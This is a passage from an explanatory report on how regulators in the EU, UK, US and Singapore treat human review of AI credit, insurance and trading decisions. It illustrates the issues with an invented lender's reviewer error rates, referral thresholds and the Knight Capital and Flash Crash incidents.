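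The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants could lose their protection. The lender could say that its loan officer had made the decision, the bureau could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender often couldn't explain a score that another company had calculated.

The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high agreement rate is also ambiguous, because even perfect reviewers at the invented lender would accept 96% of the AI's recommendations. A court could better judge whether reviewers were genuinely involved from how long they spent on each file, whether they opened the documents, and what reasons they gave for their overrides.

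If the lender buys its scores, the ruling is mainly a problem for the bureau, which must qualify for one of the exceptions. A lender that runs its own model produces both the score and the decision, so the main issue is again whether its reviewers have any real influence on the decision.

### What the applicant can ask to know

To contest a decision, a person needs to know how it was made. In a second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer's credit was not good enough. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had actually applied to their data.

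The explanation has to be intelligible, so sending the customer a formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead say how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

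The lender might tell the applicant who was in hospital that the estimated risk would have been 7% instead of 9% without the three missed payments. The applicant would then know to send the hospital letter, and the reviewer would have a specific point to reconsider.

Both rulings concern fully automated decisions, but a newer law also covers decisions in which a person took part. Under Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The intervention includes a clear explanation, a chance for the consumer to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. So even a lender that has a person review every file needs someone to review it again when a consumer asks.

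### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act classes some financial uses of AI as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not list trading, car insurance or loans to companies as high-risk.

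Article 14 applies mainly to the firm that builds the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the risks, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
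- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the bank or insurer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A lender that builds its own credit model also has the developer's duties.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

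A backup check can satisfy both articles. The AI Act's strictest requirement, that two people separately confirm a result, applies only to systems that identify people by their biometric data. For a credit model, it may be enough to have a human on the loop, someone who watches a dashboard and can halt the system. But that person takes no part in individual applicants' cases, so each decision remains solely automated under the GDPR. A lender could therefore meet the AI Act's standard and still owe every applicant the safeguards of Article 22.

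The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The lender's reviewers have the power to override, and training could teach them about automation bias, yet they add 88 errors a month. A regulator might argue that such oversight isn't "effective", the word Article 14 uses. That argument would be much easier to support or rebut if the lender had tested its reviewers with planted errors.

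### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how much it relied on profiling to reach the decision. Profiling is the automated assessment of personal characteristics, such as reliability or finances. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

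The new UK rules are more permissive than the EU's. A UK lender can generally let its AI decide alone on ordinary data, without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to health data, so the hospital letter causes much the same difficulty in the UK as in the EU.

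The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, addressed the same problem before the Act in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers must be active participants with the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They have to weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other factors. The regulator also said that automation bias, or a system whose output the reviewer can't interpret, can make a review meaningless.

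By this standard, most of the invented lender's reviews probably don't count, because a reviewer with 62 files a day can't consider all the data in each one. The lender would then owe applicants the same safeguards as if it had no reviewers. A UK lender that can't afford 21 reviewers might do better to state that its decisions are automated and assign its eight people to the applicants who object.

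The regulator's standard comes closer than anything in the AI Act to making the reviewer an active partner, because it requires the reviewer to read the case and be able to change the outcome. But it allows the reviewer to see the AI's recommendation first and does not make them personally accountable for the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In US federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Neither requires a person to take part in the decision. A fully automated refusal is lawful if the reasons are accurate and the lender has not broken other rules, such as those against discrimination.

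Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group for tighter financial regulation, described the current state of this duty in a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. In 2023 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders not to use its sample forms and checklists if these didn't reflect the actual reason for a refusal. The agency has since withdrawn that guidance, but the statute has not changed. According to Better Markets, CFPB examiners found in early 2025 that AI-driven scoring models were producing refusals that lenders could not explain as the law requires.

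Adding a reviewer doesn't solve that problem. If nobody can tell why the model recommended declining an application, any plausible reason the reviewer writes down for the applicant is a guess.

A reviewer can create a new legal risk. The official commentary on Regulation B says that when a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons it gives for declining an applicant must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the AI recommends approving someone and the reviewer declines because something about the file feels wrong, the notice must give the reviewer's actual reason, and that reason must be specific. For the hospital applicant, the lender could comply with the duty to give reasons by stating that the applicant had missed payments, even if nobody had considered the illness.

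Better Markets also objects to recent changes in discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a practice that hurts a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 to remove this basis for liability in credit decisions. The group cites the student lender Earnest Operations as an example of what disparate impact analysis can reveal. Earnest paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Its AI model had used the average default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores.

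People reviewing one file at a time would have been unlikely to notice this, because a college's default rate is a real figure and would have looked correct in each file. A law requiring human involvement in every file would not necessarily have led anyone to compare results across applicants.

### Model-risk guidance that leaves out newer AI

US banks also answer to supervisors, who since 2011 had expected them to test and control their models under detailed guidance. The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, announced the new version in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models.

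The agencies say the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

If the invented lender were a large national bank, the guidance would cover its credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads hospital letters and advises the reviewer about them, although the language model could well change who gets a loan. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

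Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion. It argues that the old guidance treated novelty and complexity as increasing model risk, so they are poor reasons for leaving a system out. The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited older statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. But it says the risk lies in removing a framework without replacing it.

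The column also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was in effect a rule. Banks that remember this may be slow to believe that the new version is optional.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

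The OCC explains in a footnote that "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the title covers the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term, which comes from an executive order, does not refer to a machine that surpasses humans. For practical purposes, a bank can read "SI" as "AI", though the framework is mainly about generative AI and agents because the April guidance already covers other models.

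The framework has two familiar kinds of human control. A human in the loop gives approval in advance, while a human on the loop monitors. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the person on the loop needs "authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability matters because any authority that Citigroup's monitors had was of little use when they escalated none of their alerts.

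The framework also illustrates how a bank could sort AI systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it to act, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster lists further factors for assessing each use, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how well it can explain it. Higher-risk uses may justify tighter limits on what the system does alone, more direct human oversight and more independent testing.

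If human oversight counts as a factor, a bank could put a system in a lower tier because a person reviews it. If the invented lender did this, it would be using a review that increases its errors to justify the lower tier. An examiner could guard against that by asking for the reviewers' catch rate and false-overturn rate before accepting the tier.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should also not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework will still influence banks, because Morrison Foerster and other advisers can now tell their clients what examiners may ask about.

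The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human then "reviewed, edited, and approved" it. This met the framework's own definition of human-in-the-loop control. As with the reviewers at the invented lender, the approval alone doesn't show how closely that person read the draft.

### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets criticised the framework on 23 November 2026. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three main objections.

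Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, said the framework fails to deal with models that turn down creditworthy applicants without giving a clear reason. This is partly right. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework recognises that AI's complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. The duty to give reasons therefore still applies. But Better Markets wants examiners to treat an unexplainable credit model as unacceptable, and the framework doesn't instruct them to do so.

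Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability, said the framework omits the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. The framework does mention boards and senior managers, who, in Morrison Foerster's summary, "may" identify accountable executives, assign responsibilities and receive information about important uses of AI. Basil's complaint seems fair if it is about the wording, because "may" leaves a board free not to name an accountable executive.

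Basil also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as one, and banks need not define a separate AI risk appetite, meaning a statement of how much AI risk they will accept. But according to Morrison Foerster, the framework also suggests that boards may establish one. The two positions can be reconciled because the statement is optional, but they give little help to a bank deciding where to set its limits.

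In its August submission, Better Markets instead calls for specific and accurate reasons for each refusal, notice when AI played a material part, and a workable way to contest errors. It also proposes controls both before and after a lender starts using a model, such as discrimination tests, independent audits, records from which any decision can be reconstructed, and a named person accountable for the system. These controls do not include a reviewer for every decision. On this point, Better Markets, one of the framework's strongest critics, is close to the supporters of automated limits and an accountable manager, although it wants the law to enforce them.

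### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out of their April guidance.

Under the draft, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls, including human oversight, would be stronger for systems that matter more. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for all of this. A backup check could satisfy these expectations for many uses, and low-risk systems might need less.

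Consultation on the draft closed on 31 January 2026, and the regulator proposed a twelve-month transition period after it issues the final version. A firm should plan from the final text, since consultations often change the details. In Singapore, breaching a guideline, even a final one, is not an offence in itself, but the regulator can take it into account when it judges how risky a firm is.

### What supervisors accept instead of reviewing every output

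Supervisors in the United States and Singapore do not expect a person to approve everything an AI system produces. Under the OCC's framework, a bank can base the level of human involvement on the number of decisions, their consequences, and how easily they can be reversed. A bank that handles a million small card payments a day could reasonably have no one review individual payments.

The framework relies on other controls instead of individual review. Morrison Foerster describes how a bank might document what a system may and may not do, restrict the data and tools it can access, and specify when it must stop for a human. The bank would monitor average performance and watch for rare events that could do serious harm. For its more powerful systems, it could rehearse how to detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it.

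These controls suit errors that form a pattern. If the invented lender's model began to misread one employer's payslips, monitoring could reveal a sudden rise in declined applications from that firm's staff. Monitoring is much worse at finding an isolated mistake, such as attributing a debt to the wrong person because two people share a name. The applicant is usually best placed to notice that kind of mistake, which is a practical argument for the European rights to an explanation and a human review on request.

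Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), another law firm's commentary, quotes the OCC as supporting banks that bring AI into "core functions" as long as they manage the risk and obey the law. US supervisors have not turned against human oversight, and the OCC's position leaves each bank to decide where human involvement would help most.

### Whether any regime requires a partner

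| Regime | Decisions covered | What a person must be able to do | Is a backup check enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals | Change the decision after considering all relevant data, either in every case or, under an exception, usually on request | Yes, if the reviewer really considers the case |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | Explain, listen to the consumer and review the decision on request | Yes, but the consumer can still ask for another review |
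| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Individuals' credit scoring; risk and pricing in life and health insurance | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Yes |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions about individuals without meaningful human involvement | Intervene and reconsider on request | Yes, if it is meaningful; on ordinary data, the firm can often do without one |
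| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar adverse actions | Nothing, though the lender must give accurate reasons | The law doesn't require one |
| US: model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Banks' statistical models, but not generative AI or agents | Nothing enforceable | The guidance doesn't require one |
| US: OCC framework, November 2026 | National banks' use of AI, mainly generative AI and agents | Nothing enforceable; examiners may ask about approval or monitoring | The framework doesn't require one |
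| Singapore: draft guidelines | Financial institutions' use of AI | Oversee the system in proportion to its risk | Probably, for many uses |

None of these regimes requires a person to share decisions with an AI as an active partner, or a firm to give anyone ethical authority. The European and British rules come closest, because someone must listen to the applicant and have the power to change the result. But a reviewer could still read the hospital letter carefully, confirm that the risk is 9% and the cut-off is 8%, and decline the loan again without breaking the rules on human involvement.

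## Choosing which decisions get a checker, a partner or neither

Most firms can legally choose which decisions their staff review. The invented lender has eight people review all 10,000 applications, and they add 88 errors a month. It would probably do better to send them only the applications where a person is likely to help and leave the rest to the AI, within limits managers approve in advance.

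### Six questions to ask in order

A firm can sort its decisions by asking six questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How much time is there before the action does harm? If a person can't read the case and react in that time, no one can usefully check or share the decision, and the firm has to rely on limits.
2. How much harm would a mistake do? The answer caps what the firm should spend on a review.
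3. Can the firm undo the action? If it can do so cheaply, and somebody would notice the mistake, a check after the fact may be enough.
4. How can anyone tell whether the result is right? If a program can test it, a program should. If a person can compare it with documents, a backup checker can work. If the only test is whether a business survives the next five years, a checker has little to check against.
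5. Does the person know something that the model doesn't, or could they find it out? If so, an active partner may improve the decision.
6. Does the case raise a question of value that the firm's policy hasn't settled? If so, it needs someone with ethical authority, even if the AI's prediction is excellent.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, also lists verifiability, reversibility and the severity of failure among the task features that matter. It says that tasks that are hard to verify need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. The questions about time and private knowledge come from experience in trading and lending.

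| Decision | Time | Harm, and undoing it | How to verify | What a person may know | Value question | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud block | Under a second | Usually small; a call lifts the block | Ask the cardholder | Little | Rare | Neither |
| Small loan | Hours | Moderate; partly reversible | Documents now, repayment later | Something, after a phone call | Hardship | Neither for most files, a checker for doubtful ones |
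| Large business loan | Weeks | Large; hard to undo | Few similar loans to compare | Often a lot | Sometimes | Partner |
| Insurance claim | Days | Small for a wrong payment, severe for a wrong denial of treatment | Policy and medical file | The patient's circumstances | Hardship | Neither for payments, a checker or partner for denials |
| Investment advice | Days | Large but slow; undoing it costs fees and tax | Takes years | The client's plans | The client's own goals | Partner |
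| High-frequency trading | Milliseconds | Potentially ruinous; hard to undo | Compare orders with limits | Nothing in time | Only when setting limits | Neither |

When an AI system blocks a card, the customer is the best reviewer because they know whether they are buying shoes in Lisbon. The bank can ask them by text in seconds, while an employee could only guess. An employee is a better reviewer when a customer tries to transfer their life savings to a new account, because the transfer can wait an hour and the money may never come back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of layered oversight, in which people set objectives and review overall performance for the whole system, monitor it while it runs, and approve individual decisions only above a certain value or when the customer is vulnerable.

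Insurance claims show why one process may need two roles. An insurer that wrongly pays a $200 claim loses $200, but a patient who is wrongly refused an operation may go without it. So software can pay routine claims alone, while a doctor should open the patient's file before the insurer denies a claim. Former Cigna staff said the company's doctors did not do this.

The case for a partner in large business loans rests on evidence that lenders often know things about small private companies that a model doesn't. The partner still needs testing, since the officers at the Zhejiang lender slightly reduced average profit. Similarly, an investment adviser may know that a client wants to retire at 58 or expects to support a parent. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects AI to have only low to medium autonomy in portfolio management, because managers owe clients a legal duty of care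 and must follow their mandates. Gong expects medium autonomy in trading, within narrow mandates.

### The argument for automatic limits

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, argues against relying on people to oversee automated systems in fast markets. People can't think or react at the speed of those systems, so their oversight is fragile and often illusory, even though regulators and firms have assumed that a human in the loop keeps the systems accountable.

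The paper proposes three replacements. Circuit breakers that adjust to conditions would halt trading automatically when something looks wrong. Firms would approve constraints on a model before it runs. The systems would monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to a person. The evidence comes from cognitive science, research on how people work with machines, and past failures, including Knight Capital and the Flash Crash. The official records of both events support much of the argument, but they also show people failing at tasks they had plenty of time to do.

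### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a software update nearly ruined the firm. In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code happened to reuse the setting that switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody had retested Power Peg afterward.

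When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a connected limit would have tripped almost at once.

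The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

All this supports automatic limits. But Knight also had several days in which a second technician could have compared the eight servers, and the SEC found that such a check could have prevented the incident. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even after the opening, 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect a router, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

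An existing automatic limit didn't help either. Knight capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212.

Knight also suggests that an accountable manager, the other half of the case against reviewers, can sign off with as little real scrutiny as a reviewer. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers already had to have automatic controls on their orders, and their chief executives had to certify those controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, relying on statements from eight senior employees. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not notice and believed that the controls met the rule. The firm's first assessment had mostly listed its existing controls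 and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million, in its first case under the rule.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", so it sold faster as volume rose. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' orders shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

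At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) US Senate testimony for the exchange operator CME. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. CME had set it to trigger when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could still enter or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

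No person could have noticed that fall, judged it and stopped the market in half a second. This is the best evidence for the argument in *Illusion of Control*, though one recovery after a pause can't prove that the pause caused it.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In June the SEC approved a halt for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange once the share's price had moved 10% within five minutes.

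### Who chooses the limits

Somebody at CME chose six points and five seconds, and somebody at the fund chose 9% of volume and no minimum price. Supporters of human control can reply that automatic limits don't replace human judgement, because people exercise it earlier, when they set the limits. In the personal blog post *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod's version of this reply is that nobody can approve every order in a fast market, so meaningful control lies in setting limits and approving strategies.

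*Illusion of Control* is consistent with most of this, since someone has to approve a constraint before the model runs. The remaining disagreement is about when people judge best. A risk manager with time can compare several limits, look at past crashes and ask colleagues, while a trader watching a price fall can't. But the risk manager has to imagine the failure in advance, and Knight's managers did not foresee that a router would fail to stop sending orders.

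Some cases therefore still need human oversight as they happen. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, notes that many realistic deployments keep such oversight for very large position changes, sudden shifts in market behavior, and tool failures. It recommends that firms specify when human approval is mandatory. That would have helped at Knight, where staff had to work out what they were allowed to do during the emergency.

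### Whether the argument carries over to lending

In lending, a person has time to read the file, so the argument about speed doesn't apply. The argument about attention still does, because a reviewer with eight minutes per file may be no more use than one with eight milliseconds. Some regulators hold a similar view outside trading. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think human checks on individual outputs are an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to make somebody responsible for the whole process.

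A lender can also use circuit breakers. Suppose it normally declines 40% of its 500 applications a day. Chance typically moves that share by about 2 percentage points, so a rule that suspends automatic declines at 47% would very rarely be triggered by chance. If a faulty update made the model decline two-thirds of applicants, the rule would stop it within hours, while each reviewer, seeing 62 files, might think it was a bad day. In practice the lender would need a somewhat looser limit, since an advertising campaign can also change who applies.

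The third part of the proposal, sending only ambiguous cases to a person, is probably the most useful to a lender, but it needs a numerical definition of "ambiguous".

### The referral rule

A review helps if the errors it prevents are worth more than the good decisions it spoils plus the cost of the reviewer's time. The lender's planted-error test gave a catch rate of 50% and a false-overturn rate of 3%. An error costs $2,000. A 20-minute review costs $20, at $60 an hour. If *p* is the chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong, the expected gain from one review is:

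*p* × 0.50 × $2,000 − (1 − *p*) × 0.03 × $2,000 − $20 = $1,060*p* − $80

This equals zero when *p* is about 7.5%. The lender should refer a file to a reviewer only if the AI's chance of error is higher than that. At the average of 4%, the lender loses about $38 per review. Reviewing all 10,000 files loses it $376,000 a month, of which $200,000 pays for the reviewers' time.

To use the rule, the lender has to know which files are riskier than average. The model's 9% estimate for the hospital applicant won't do, because that is the chance of default and not the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The lender can estimate the second figure from audited files, by checking how often senior underwriters disagreed with the AI on similar applications. Files near the cut-off, with missing documents or with irregular income, will probably have more errors. Suppose the estimates come out like this:

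| AI's chance of error | Applications | AI errors | Gain per review | Gain from reviewing the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,500 | 65 | −$69 | −$451,000 |
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 | −$38 | −$75,000 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | $47 | $47,000 |
| 27% | 500 | 135 | $206 | $103,000 |

If the lender refers only the last two groups to its reviewers, it gains about $150,000 a month. Errors fall to about 310, compared with 400 for the AI alone and 488 when the same reviewers check everything.

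Eight people who each spend 120 hours a month on reviews have 960 hours, enough for 2,880 reviews of 20 minutes each, so they can easily handle the 1,500 referred files. Using the remaining capacity to review 1,380 files from the 4% group would lose about $52,000. Even if the reviewers would otherwise be idle and their time added no extra cost, a review would pay for itself only if the chance of error were above 5.7%. The spare hours are better spent on phone calls to applicants, hardship cases and the second reviews that European customers can demand. If a recession pushed 4,000 files above the threshold, the lender would have to start with those most likely to contain errors and leave some worthwhile reviews undone.

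A bigger loan doesn't by itself justify a review. If an error cost $200,000 instead of $2,000, the $20 review cost would hardly matter, but wrongly overturning a correct decision would also cost 100 times more. With these reviewers, the threshold never falls below 5.7%, however large the loan. To make reviews worthwhile on safer files, the lender needs better reviewers. A catch rate of 70% and a false-overturn rate of 2% would lower the threshold for the ordinary $2,000 error to about 4.2%.

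The lender may get some of that improvement without further changes, because it measured the two rates when reviewers had under eight minutes per file, and they would now have 20. One referred file in six would also contain an error, and people look harder when they expect to find something. But reviewers might also overturn more good decisions, and referred files are likely to be harder to judge. The lender should repeat its test on referred files before trusting the 7.5%.

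A purely financial rule also leaves out some reasons for involving a person. Even if the recommendation for the hospital applicant is very unlikely to be wrong, someone may still need to decide whether the hardship policy applies. In the EU, decisions on the 8,500 files that nobody reads would be solely automated, so the lender would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

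The rule depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong, so it fails when the AI is wrong about a file that looks safe. The application with the misread payslip, for example, looks like a clear decline, so the lender puts it in the 1% group and no reviewer sees it. Under the old system, a reviewer had eight minutes with the file and might have opened the payslip.

If an update caused 255 such errors a month among the 8,500 files that the lender doesn't refer, they would cost $510,000, more than three times what the referral rule gains. The lender's reports would look normal, because the system that estimates the chance of error would still give 1% for most of those files.

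So the lender should also review a random sample of the files that it doesn't refer. Having underwriters assess 300 applications from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer, takes 100 hours and costs $6,000. The lender expects 145 errors among the 8,500 files, or about five in the sample. After the faulty update it would find about 14, too many to put down to chance. The sample has to be random because choosing files that look suspicious would miss the same ones again.

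Reviewing the sample also gives underwriters practice. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, points out that AI often helps beginners most, and that they traditionally learned by doing the tasks it now does. The sample would show them ordinary applications as well as the most unusual 15%.

### Published delegation matrices

Several writers have proposed grids for deciding how much to delegate. Sisodia's Decision Delegation Matrix compares the consequences of a decision and how easily the firm can reverse it with how well someone can independently verify the result:

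| | Weak verification | Strong verification |
|---|---|---|
| Higher consequence, harder to reverse | Human-owned: AI finds and summarises information, and people decide | Co-decision: AI recommends or prepares an action, and a person must sign off |
| Lower consequence, easier to reverse | Assist: people check the AI's output before using it | Bounded execution: AI acts within limits, with monitoring and a way to reverse actions |

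The matrix and the six questions lead to the same result for many decisions. Card blocks and well-documented small loans fall under bounded execution, and large business loans are human-owned or shared. Gong's similar principle is that delegation should depend on a decision's materiality, reversibility and legal consequences, and that people should approve high-impact actions. The OCC also bases its risk tiers on consequences rather than technical sophistication.

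The two approaches lead to different results for high-frequency trading. Under the matrix, a person would own or sign off each decision because the trades have large consequences and are hard to reverse, but nobody can do that in a millisecond. If the first question is how much time is available, people instead approve the trading strategy and its limits.

Another weakness of the "human-owned" box is that it assigns people the decisions that are hardest to verify, whether or not people make them better. At the American car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied, underwriters did worst relative to the machine on complicated, risky loans. Sisodia says elsewhere that a mix of human and AI is more valuable when important information is hard to encode, which is close to the question about private knowledge. The matrix would be more useful if it included that condition. Sisodia presents the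 matrix as a synthesis of other research, not a regulatory standard, and firms should test its recommendations on their own decisions.

### Raising autonomy in stages

A grid's answer can become wrong as a system improves or its supplier alters it. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, suggested that banks increase AI's authority in stages, as traders had done with electronic trading. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) describes three stages, in which AI first supplies information for human decisions, then works as a co-pilot, and finally acts for people as an agent. Hsu said the dangers of weak controls rise steeply with each stage, so a bank should have controls in place and settle who is accountable before it moves on.

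Hsu's stages don't include a test for when to move from one to the next. The invented lender could use its 7.5% referral threshold as that test. It would keep reviewing the supposedly safe group of 6,500 until it had audited 300 of those files. If three were wrong, the true error rate would very likely be below 3%, well under the threshold, and the lender could let the AI decide that group alone.

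A firm must also be willing to reduce the autonomy it has given AI. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that firms under pressure to produce more tend to delegate more and more. It recommends a written register of what each team has delegated, at what level of autonomy and with what results. Teams would use recorded error rates to raise or lower the level, treat lowering it as routine rather than as an admission of failure, and plan how much time they need for checking.

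That last step is easy to neglect. If an update raised the error rate in the group of 6,500 files to 9%, the rule would send them all back to the reviewers. Reading them would take about 2,170 hours a month, more than twice the hours eight people have. The lender would have to hire reviewers quickly or make applicants wait, unless it could return to the previous version of the model.

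## Designing the screen and the order of judgement

The AI is wrong on 17% of the 1,500 files that the invented lender refers to its reviewers each month. What the screen shows, and in what order, partly determines how many of these errors the reviewers catch. Researchers have compared many of the options, though more often with X-rays, used cars and essays than with loans.

### Who judges first

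People anchor more strongly on a number when they see it before the facts. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some participants saw a number before reading background information, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups then made an estimate. On average, the first group's estimates moved 51% of the way from the number to the true value, and the second group's moved 68%.

Suppose a lender declines applicants whose risk is above 8%, and its AI puts one applicant's risk at 12% when it is really 5%. At the experiment's rates, a reviewer who sees the AI's figure before reading the file would settle on about 8.4% and decline the loan. A reviewer who reads the file first would settle on about 7.2% and approve it. The experiment did not involve loans, so this only illustrates how the order could change a decision.

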